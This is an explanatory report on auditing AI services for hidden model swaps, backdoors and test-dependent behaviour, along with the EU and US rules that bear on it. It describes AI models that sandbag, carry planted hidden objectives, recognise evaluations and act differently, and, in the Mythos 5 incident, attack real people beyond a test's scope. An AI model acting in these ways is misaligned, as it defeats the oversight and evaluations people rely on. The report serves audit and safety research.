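According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, FlashProve can handle a model with 400 billion parameters, and each proof is about 19 megabytes. By default, a proof checks a single token, the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but more loosely. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices a model makes when it writes, and a reply still passes if the provider cuts it short.

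Solberg built a competing system, Sable, which proves the whole reply, including the random choices and the stopping point. Generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text, and costs about 6 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and if a company used them for a secret model, the weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public. Sable also proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. For one model, this version's top choice of next token matched the original's 86% of the time, so the proof holds only if the provider serves the whole-number version.

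Neither proof would reveal a change to a hidden system prompt that the provider had not committed to. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's design, includes the hidden prompts and the sampling rule in the commitment. To save time, it checks random pieces of the computation. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers that use a cheaper model to save money, which would affect nearly all of the computation. A harmful behaviour might need only a few altered words, and Song says the system does not protect against small changes to the output.

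Other designs save money by verifying only some requests. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking a small fraction of them reduces a service's capacity by less than 1%. If a model swap affected 0.06% of requests, an outside auditor who could check 5,000 requests chosen at random from all users' traffic would have a 95% chance of checking at least one affected request, without creating any accounts.

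Trusted hardware is an alternative to cryptographic proofs. It runs a program in a protected part of a chip, and the chip signs a statement of what code and data were loaded. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype in which the auditor's test and the provider's model, a version of Llama 3.1, run together inside such hardware. Neither side has to reveal its test or model to the other. A public registry records the signed result so users can check that they are using the model that passed.

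As Song points out, this moves the trust to the chip's manufacturer, whose keys and firmware have to be secure. The signed statement is also of little use unless outsiders know what the software it names does, so Cai and colleagues call for open-source components and a reliable way to publish the fingerprints of approved models.

All these methods establish which model ran. That is enough to expose a secret swap if the auditor and the public check against the same commitment. Otherwise, a company could commit to two models and send the regulator valid proofs for one and its customers valid proofs for the other, and only someone who compared the two commitments would notice. None of these checks would detect a trigger inside the committed model or prompt, because the company would be running what it committed to.

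### What more disclosure would catch

Regulators can also demand to see how a company built its model. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, asked what that would reveal about a company that picks a model for its convenient answers. Many models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual people. A lender that wants to refuse a particular applicant could edit a finished model until it does. Or it could train hundreds of ordinary models and keep one that happens to refuse. Chou and colleagues set out which levels of disclosure would expose each method:

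| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Hand-picked model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| The above, and permission to send test questions | Missed | Missed |
| The above, and the training data and code | Caught | Missed |
| The above, and a plan registered before the models were trained | Caught | Caught |

An auditor can't tell from the training data and code that a company picked its model over hundreds of others, because there is nothing wrong with the model itself. Rerunning the code produces the same model, and the company can choose not to disclose the ones it rejected.

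A company can change many individual predictions by choosing among ordinary models. In a dataset of 563 criminal defendants, the researchers could reverse the prediction for 38% of the defendants using models that scored within 1% of the best one on a standard measure of accuracy. When they also required the models to do well on several other measures, they could reverse it for 23%.

Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards in ten areas, including hiring, credit and insurance, and found that none of the areas required companies to register a plan in advance. They accept that this would be impractical for products that change constantly, and recommend that companies keep dated versions of their models instead. A dated archive would help auditors detect intermittent switches, because an auditor who arrived on an off day could still test the version from the day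 before. The archive would need to include the server settings as well as the model.

The table assumes that companies are vague but do not lie outright, because they fear penalties. A company that secretly sends the auditor's questions to a different model has already risked those penalties, and it could also leave the routing rule out of the code it gives the auditor.

Inspection also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that if secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a classifier can add a hidden trigger that no feasible amount of querying will find. They also proved that in two simple kinds of model, the trigger can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and training data. This second result assumes that two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors for one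 kind of model and sparse PCA for the other, are as hard as researchers believe.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this doesn't apply to every hidden trigger. If an attacker installs a trigger only by mislabelling training examples, a defender with full access to the model can reconstruct it from as many labelled examples as the attacker used, because the defender can repeat the same training. This is little help to someone auditing a deployer, because the deployer can change the weights directly and the auditor seldom has any examples of the trigger to learn from.

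### From yes-or-no answers to text

Most of these results concern systems that answer yes or no, such as a loan model. The argument about a single interface also applies to chatbots, since it depends only on the company controlling what the auditor sees. The theorem on choosing questions covers yes-or-no models. It probably extends to large language models, because they can fit almost any set of answers, but nobody has proved this in the work described here.

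The auditor can also calculate the minimum number of altered answers if it reduces each reply to a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether the reply is harmful. Godinot and colleagues note that their method works for any measure if there is a limit on how much a single answer can change it. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 3% of 1,000 dangerous prompts and the rule allows 1%. The company has to replace only 20 replies to meet the limit, which it could do by sending those prompts to a more cautious model.

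Canaries provide much weaker evidence for text. A loan model gives the same applicant the same answer each time, so one mismatch is strong evidence, but an honest chatbot's answers vary. If the judged result changes on 5% of repeats, 50 canaries will produce two or three mismatches even when no replies are replaced. Replacing 20 replies in 1,000 would add about one more.

Private knowledge of the right answers is also harder to get, because most prompts have many acceptable replies. Hiding the questions works for a fixed list of prompts, but not for a conversation in which each question depends on the previous reply.

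Statistical tests designed for text, such as Model Equality Testing, avoid judging individual replies, but they can miss a model swap that affects only a small share of them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports better detection than earlier tests when a swap affects only some replies, but its results also depend on how large that share is. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that these tests compare a service with one reference configuration, so an honest provider that changes how it runs the model can be falsely accused of replacing it.

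Auditors also have to decide which replies are harmful, usually with another AI model, and even rare mistakes by that model matter when the behaviour is rare. Checking 5,000 replies gives an auditor a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs 0.06% of the time, and would turn up three cases on average. If the model wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, there will also be about five false alarms, so a person has to read every flagged reply.

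## Experiments with planted conditional behaviour in AI models

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a commercial chatbot rarely learns whether the audit missed something. Researchers can avoid this problem by training an unwanted behaviour into a model and asking other people, or an AI agent, to look for it. Because the researchers know which models have the behaviour, they can count how often a detection method finds it and, if they also test models without it, how often the method raises a false alarm.

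Hubinger and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments of this kind in 2024. As Ferrara summarises it, they trained models to write either secure code or code with security flaws, depending on a cue such as the year in the prompt. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and adversarial training could make it harder to detect. The experiment left open how well an auditor who knew nothing about the cue could find such behaviour.

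### Blind auditing games

In a blind auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. The game did not include decoys, so it did not show how often the teams would have reported a hidden objective in a model that had none.

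The UK AI Security Institute used decoys in a game about sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that these models had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

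The auditors, also three or four people, had 160 person-hours. They could question the models, read transcripts and examine the models' internal activity, but they could not train them. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They classed all three honest models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two actual sandbaggers. Calling every model honest would have been correct for three of the five.

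The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 correct examples from each test. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, because its score jumped after training on a single example. They still judged only two of the five models correctly. Training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a jump did not prove sandbagging.

Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagger, so an evaluator who only wants to measure a model's capabilities may not need to determine whether it was sandbagging. Training on examples from other tests did not work. The method is also less useful for finding a harmful behaviour, because the auditor would have to guess the behaviour before choosing examples.

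The study used one team of auditors and ten models, including five from an easier trial game, so it cannot give a reliable detection rate. However, its setup is unusually relevant to dishonest deployers because, as Taylor and colleagues note, a red team that trains the behaviour into a model represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators.

### AuditBench

Human auditors can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, one for each combination of 14 planted behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess to them. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them was right.

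| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper that starts many replies for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that has the model continue plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

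Sheshadri and colleagues class the three best tools as black-box tools because they do not require the model's weights. But an ordinary chat app does not normally let a customer use any of them, so an outside auditor with a customer account is closer to the first row. Without the helper, a second AI model that produced many varied prompts, the agent did no better with the same techniques than with ordinary chat.

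Access to the weights did not always help. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession. The agent sometimes followed false leads from these tools or failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence.

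Success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. The plain-text helper found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group of models. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. An auditor of a real product would not know which group the product's model resembled.

The scoring was also generous, since an auditor who made ten accusations against a company would be wrong about most of them. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

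One of the 14 behaviours resembles favouring inspectors. The model gave only positive feedback to users who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that used the weights helped. With the tool that had the model write users' messages, the agent succeeded in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model. These messages often came from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies.

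The imaginary users reflected the examples in the model's training data. AuditBench did not test what an agent could do with that data, but an auditor who had it could probably have found the same clue with a text search. Chou and colleagues' analysis of disclosure likewise concluded that auditors with the training data and code would detect an edited model that they would miss by asking questions alone. But if a rule on the company's server had caused the favouritism, neither the training data nor the imaginary users would have contained evidence of it.

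### Ferrara's probing protocol

Ferrara proposes a more systematic search that requires only queries. The auditor keeps the task the same and changes one kind of possible trigger at a time:

- the wording or format of the prompt;
- metadata, such as the API endpoint or system prompt;
- who the user appears to be;
- how closely the questions as a group resemble a known test;
- signs that someone is monitoring the model.

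The result is a list of five numbers,

s = (Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃, Δ₄, Δ₅),

where Δᵢ is the change in behaviour when only the *i*th kind of trigger changes. Suppose an auditor asks 100 risky questions, and about five answers switch between refusal and compliance whenever the auditor repeats them. If the five changes lead to 6, 5, 24, 4 and 7 switches, the model or service is probably responding to who the user appears to be. If all five numbers are close to five, the auditor has found no sign of a trigger of these kinds.

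Ferrara acknowledges that the protocol would miss a trigger outside the five kinds it tests, and that it shows roughly what the system responds to but not how. The protocol could also miss a trigger that combines two conditions. Suppose a harmful behaviour appears only for new accounts in Brazil, and the auditor starts with an old account in Belgium. Changing only the country or only the account's age would not reveal the behaviour. To test every combination of five conditions with two values each, the auditor would need 32 setups instead of six.

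Each kind of trigger also has many possible values. The Anthropic favouritism in AuditBench was easy to confirm once the agent varied the user's employer, but an auditor who tried only teachers, doctors and journalists would have missed it. The protocol also doesn't help with a flag that turns the behaviour on for a random 0.01% of accounts, because the auditor has no condition to change.

Ferrara published the protocol in June 2026 without testing it empirically, and listed a trial on major AI models among the experiments still needed.

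### Models that recognise a test

If a chatbot behaves better in an audit than in ordinary use, the cause may be the model's own ability to detect audits rather than anything the deployer did. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big commercial developers did best in its family.

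These scores measure how well a model can identify a test when asked to look for one. They don't show how often it looks for one unprompted, or whether it then acts differently. The scores also depend on the choice of transcripts. All the models tended to rate conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini, so a careless mixture of transcripts can change which model appears most aware.

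Evaluators usually check whether a model notices a test on its own by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute that show why this can mislead. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0%, so an evaluator who counted only those remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

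Donnelly and colleagues also planted a behaviour of their own to study this silent awareness. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to include the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The researchers used the sign to identify which answers to examine, and checked whether existing tools could predict it from the model's internal activity. They tried three families of tools, including ten linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a pattern in that activity. None of the tools predicted the sign reliably.

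The sign is an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to the MMLU knowledge test, but in only 5% of answers to harmful requests in the HarmBench safety test and about 15% of ordinary conversations. The model seems to have reacted mostly to questions that looked like they came from an exam. But when the system prompt said that an evaluation was under way, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%, so the idea of being tested did affect how often the sign appeared.

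### Considering a test and acting differently

On 2 December 2026, UK AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

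That does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. It might have considered the possibility and rejected it, or believed it and carried on as usual. What the auditor needs to know is

P(harm | model thinks the situation is real) − P(harm | model thinks it is a test),

and the 96% figure gives neither term.

It would also help to know how often the same model has such thoughts in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for another model, Beam. In most of the safety tests, Beam mentioned being tested about as often as it did with real users. According to the report, a model that says nothing about a test may still have recognised it.

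Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring an effect. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an AI judge reviewed evidence of Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse. Similar tools failed in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, which is another reason for caution, though they studied a much smaller model.

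Experiments that try to directly measure how models' thoughts about a test affect their behaviour have produced conflicting results. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

A model that believes it is in a test may also behave worse. During a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without a valid basis, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend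 that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also stop an assessment altogether. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

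### Telling the model's switch from the deployer's

A clean result loses much of its value if either the model or the deployer can recognise the test. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, illustrate this with an AI coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time, whether or not it was in a test, its chance of passing 1,000 tests would be

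0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004.

After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the assistant is misaligned would therefore be less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant recognised every test and behaved well in it, it would always pass, and the chance would still be 50%. If it recognised nine tests in ten, its chance of passing all 1,000 would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and the chance that the assistant was misaligned would be about 27%. The calculation is the same if the deployer recognises the tests instead.

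To work out whether the model or the deployer's software around it is responsible, an auditor can vary the account and the text separately. If the same text gets different answers from the official account and an ordinary one, and the difference is larger than chance, the cause is not the wording and may be the deployer's routing or filters. If a test-like question and a more natural version get different answers from the same account, the model is a more likely cause. Neither comparison is conclusive, because a deployer can put account details in the system prompt, where the model reads them, and a server can scan requests for well-known test questions.

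Auditors also have to write in the same style on both accounts. A study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, one of the cases Ferrara collected, found that Claude's accuracy on science questions was 26.3 percentage points lower for some users who appeared to have broken English or little education. Two testers who wrote differently could therefore get very different results even if the company was honest.

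If the weights are public, the auditor can run the model independently with the same system prompt and settings. If the gap remains, it comes from the model, and if it disappears, it probably came from the service.

Developers can also make their tests harder for a model to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* suggests several methods, including making tests more like real use and limiting what models learn about evaluations in training. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tried making tests more realistic with GPT-5.2. On three measures, the model's awareness of being tested in simulated deployments was within 2.6 times its level in real use, much closer than in traditional tests. Such tests make the model less likely to cause a gap between test results and behaviour in real use, but a deployer could still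 recognise an outside auditor's account.

### How planted behaviours differ from real ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to do one narrow thing tends to change a small, recognisable part of its internal activity. A behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Jordan Taylor, who led the sandbagging study, wrote in a personal post that auditors can usually find hidden goals if the model is aware of them. But he added that auditors may be playing on "easy-mode" today compared with what more capable models will require.

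Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than those a model develops on its own. In the UK game, the red team directly trained the sandbagging models to underperform, so the models did not have to reason about when to do it. A model that worked out such a plan for itself might reveal it in its written reasoning.

For an auditor of a deployer, the bigger difference is that the researchers in all these experiments put the behaviour into the model's weights. None of the experiments tested whether an auditor could find a routing rule on a company's servers that switches the behaviour on.

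## What AI evaluations certify and what the rules require

An evaluation result describes one configuration of an AI system on the days of the test. Companies keep changing their products afterwards, and current law only sometimes requires them to retest or disclose the changes.

### A worked case

Suppose a laboratory tests a chatbot on 3 March. It sends 1,000 requests for help with serious crimes and gets two harmful replies. The limit is 1%, so the chatbot passes easily. By June, the company has made some ordinary changes:

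| | In the test on 3 March | In use in June |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | February's version | Retrained in April |
| Filters | Strict for everyone | Looser for business customers |
| System prompt | Asks for caution | Asks for fewer refusals |
| Routing | All requests go to the main model | Short requests go to a cheaper model |
| Tools | None | Web search and running code |
| Region | Britain | 40 countries, some with different filters |
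| Customer tier | Standard account | Also a tier for vetted security firms |

Any of these could change the rate of harmful replies. Take only the filters, and suppose business customers send a fifth of the dangerous requests and now get harmful replies to 5% of them. The overall rate becomes

0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.16%,

which is over the limit. The laboratory's result is still true of the chatbot it tested, but someone who relied on it in June would be wrong about the product on sale.

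Nobody in this example set out to fool the laboratory, but a company could do so by delaying a behaviour until after testing. Kovařík and colleagues describe HP printers that accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them after a firmware update. The rejection was programmed to begin several months after the update, which made it harder to detect. Because the trigger was a date, the printer didn't have to recognise a test.

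### Why testers may choose a configuration the public doesn't get

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 trials of seven models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during these trials. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet, as a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to find out what the models could do without them.

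Testing with the safeguards off makes sense because attackers may get round a filter, or steal the weights and run the model without one. If a model can't carry out an attack with every safeguard off, the evaluator doesn't need to know how good the safeguards are. If the evaluator leaves them on and sees no attack, they can't tell whether the model is weak or the filter is strong.

Agents took actions beyond the scope of AISI's test in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%. The safeguards were off, and AISI warns that its conditions do not reflect how the public gets these models, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see the same behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope.

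According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 comes without Fable 5's safety classifiers. Testing without those filters was therefore closer to the conditions of an invited security firm than to those of a Fable 5 subscriber.

Testers can also be wrong about their own configuration. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. A certificate based on the test plan would have wrongly listed "no internet access", so testers should record the configuration from the running system.

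An evaluator needs to test a model twice, with its safeguards off to learn what it can do and with them as released to learn what customers will encounter. The EU's code of practice for advanced models provides for access to both versions.

### The EU's rules for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the few models advanced enough to pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to society. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce those risks and report serious incidents, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

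Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how a developer can meet these duties. Companies choose whether to sign the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among those that have, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The code requires a signatory to give the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules, a report on each model before release. The report includes the system prompt, lists the versions on the market and describes how their safeguards differ. If the company later has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, it must update the report. Extra training, new tools or a material change in how its products use the model can be grounds for an update. If a deliberate change to the model prompts the update, the company must finish a new risk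 assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

These rules would cover several of the changes in the worked case, but only if the changes are "material", and the company makes that judgement first. A company that expects an update to have subtle effects, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, has little reason to reopen its report. The code also covers only systemic risks, so it may not apply to a switch that harms users on a smaller scale.

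The code gives outside evaluators fairly generous access. A company that signs it must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. Evaluators also get the models' written reasoning where it is available. The company may not train on their tests without permission or punish them for publishing, and it can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. However, the company selects the evaluators under criteria it publishes, so it knows who they are and could give them a less harmful version than its customers get.

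After release, signatories must monitor their models, including inside their own products. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the European Commission, the EU's executive, if they think the model's developer has broken the rules (European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026)). These companies could be a useful second source of evidence, since they see how the model behaves in their own traffic.

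### What the Commission can inspect and punish

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It calls talks with companies about compliance its "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use the stronger powers when talks aren't enough (European Commission, 2026).

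The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission, when it evaluates a model, request access to everything the developer's own employees can reach, including the weights, the source code and the servers that run the model. The developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. These powers are the best legal means of finding a routing rule that outsiders can't see.

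The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record the Commission's access. That makes it harder for the developer to learn which questions matter and prepare answers to them. But it could destroy useful evidence, because the logs might show whether the Commission's requests were routed the same way as everyone else's. An independent party could keep a sealed copy of the logs until the evaluation ends.

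A company also gets advance warning of a formal evaluation. *Article 92*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, requires a request for access to state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline. The company could switch off a flag that enables a harmful capability before that deadline. Access to the servers would then help mainly if the servers kept a history of changes.

The Act has no rule against a switch itself, but companies can be fined for hiding one. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, intentionally or through negligence. If the Commission asked how a model handles requests and the company left out a rule that recognises evaluators, the company would probably be liable for the omission.

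The code's glossary defines deception as behaviour by a model, and gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. It has no equivalent term for a developer that detects the evaluator.

### Changes to high-risk systems

The AI Act takes a different approach to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* includes in this a change of purpose, or any change that may affect whether the system complies. Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider planned them and had them assessed at the start.

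An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has delayed these rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It moved the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

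Even then, it will be hard to decide what counts as a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by a Brussels research centre, gives the example of a personnel department that lowers the cut-off for shortlisting candidates. The department uses the vendor's settings screen and changes no code or training data, but the system's risks may change. The vendor might also replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Whether either change requires a new assessment depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated, so providers have a reason to define its scope broadly.

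A system's behavior can also change when nobody has modified it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to decide, from those scores, when to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's vendor releases an improved version under a plan that its assessment covered. The second system now receives scores on a different scale from the ones its maker tested, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. An assessor who looked at each product separately might find nothing wrong with the update.

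These rules are hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots because, as CERRE points out, a chatbot of this kind normally has no initial conformity assessment, and so no approved version to compare it with. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or commented on the series that includes this paper, and they have an interest in where the rules draw the line, but the missing baseline follows from the Act's structure.

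### The Digital Services Act and American laws

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess their risks every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Under Article 37, they must pay for a yearly independent audit, give the auditors the data they need and refrain from "hampering, unduly influencing or undermining" the audit. A platform that behaved differently for its auditor would probably break that rule. Regulators can also ask a platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them, and can fine it up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for misleading answers.

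The DSA applies to AI tools that are part of a large platform. In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok's sexualised images, according to Help Net Security. But the audit rule protects the DSA's own audits and would not obviously cover a university researcher who opens an account.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires AI developers to publish information. Developers of the largest models must publish a report whenever they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The biggest companies must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or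 within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require them to use any.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore run many harmful experiments on its users without triggering the law's main provisions.

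New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. The US government's June 2026 framework for access to models before release is voluntary. It also concentrates on the period before release, when many of the flags and experiments that users will encounter don't yet exist.

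None of these laws contains a general ban on test-dependent behaviour like the one in vehicle law. They punish companies for lying about it or, under the DSA, for obstructing an audit. In many cases, a company that answered every question truthfully could keep a system that behaves differently when tested.

### The ban in energy testing

EU law does ban such switches in household appliances. Under Article 3 of the 2017 Energy Labelling Regulation, suppliers may not sell products designed to alter their performance automatically in test conditions to get a better result. The 2019 ecodesign rules for televisions and other displays are more specific. They ban products that can detect a test, for example by recognising its conditions or cycle, and that change their performance during it to get a better result.

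This ban on test-detecting switches depends on the switch's purpose. A television can legally dim in a dark room to save power, but not because it has detected the official test video.

The display rules also prohibit software updates from increasing a television's energy use in the original test unless its owner agreed to the change beforehand. Under the labelling regulation, owners must be able to refuse an update that would worsen the figures on the label, without avoidable loss of functions. For the products it comes to cover, the wider Ecodesign Regulation of 2024 goes further and forbids designs that make a product perform worse shortly after it enters service. This ban would apply to a timer like the one in HP's printers if the regulation covered the product and the measured quantity.

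Lawmakers could easily copy the wording for AI, but comparing a system before and after an update would be harder. A television has a declared wattage and a standard way to measure it, but there is no agreed figure for how safe a chatbot is. A fixed set of questions also loses its value once companies train on it. An AI version of the update rule would need secret tests whose results can be compared from year to year.

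### Signing the configuration

The simplest remedy in the worked example is to identify the tested configuration on the certificate. The company would calculate a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights, system prompt, filters, routing rules and tools. The laboratory would sign this fingerprint together with the date and results, and the service would publish its current fingerprint. Anyone could then see in June that the product no longer matched the one tested in March.

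This would catch ordinary drift and any declared swap. It would miss a test-detecting switch that the company left out of the fingerprint, unless the laboratory could inspect the servers or use the cryptographic and hardware checks described earlier. It would still make the lie easier to prove, because a fingerprint is specific, whereas existing rules leave room for vague descriptions, as Chou and colleagues found.

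The main objection is that services change constantly, and no laboratory could repeat its tests as often as Meta's developers change their settings. But the company could sign every change automatically and retest only those that might affect safety. A new button colour, for example, would change the fingerprint but wouldn't require a new test. Someone has to decide which changes need testing, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how that can go wrong. A short automatic test after every change to the model, prompt, filters or routing would catch some mistakes, but only in the behaviour it measures.

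Combinations of settings are harder to test. A service with ten two-way settings has 1,024 possible configurations. Six well-chosen configurations cover every combination of values for any two settings, so a laboratory could test those six and any others that many people use. It might still miss a behaviour that requires a particular combination of three settings, or one that occurs rarely in a configuration it did test.

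### Declaring the conditions

Rules could also require a company to declare every condition that changes how safely its product behaves, and how the product behaves when the condition is and isn't met. American carmakers already do this for their emission controls. The declaration would have to cover both kinds of switch, including an experiment on 0.01% of users, which testers are unlikely to encounter. A dishonest company would leave its switch out, but the omission would be an offence even if nobody could prove why the switch existed.

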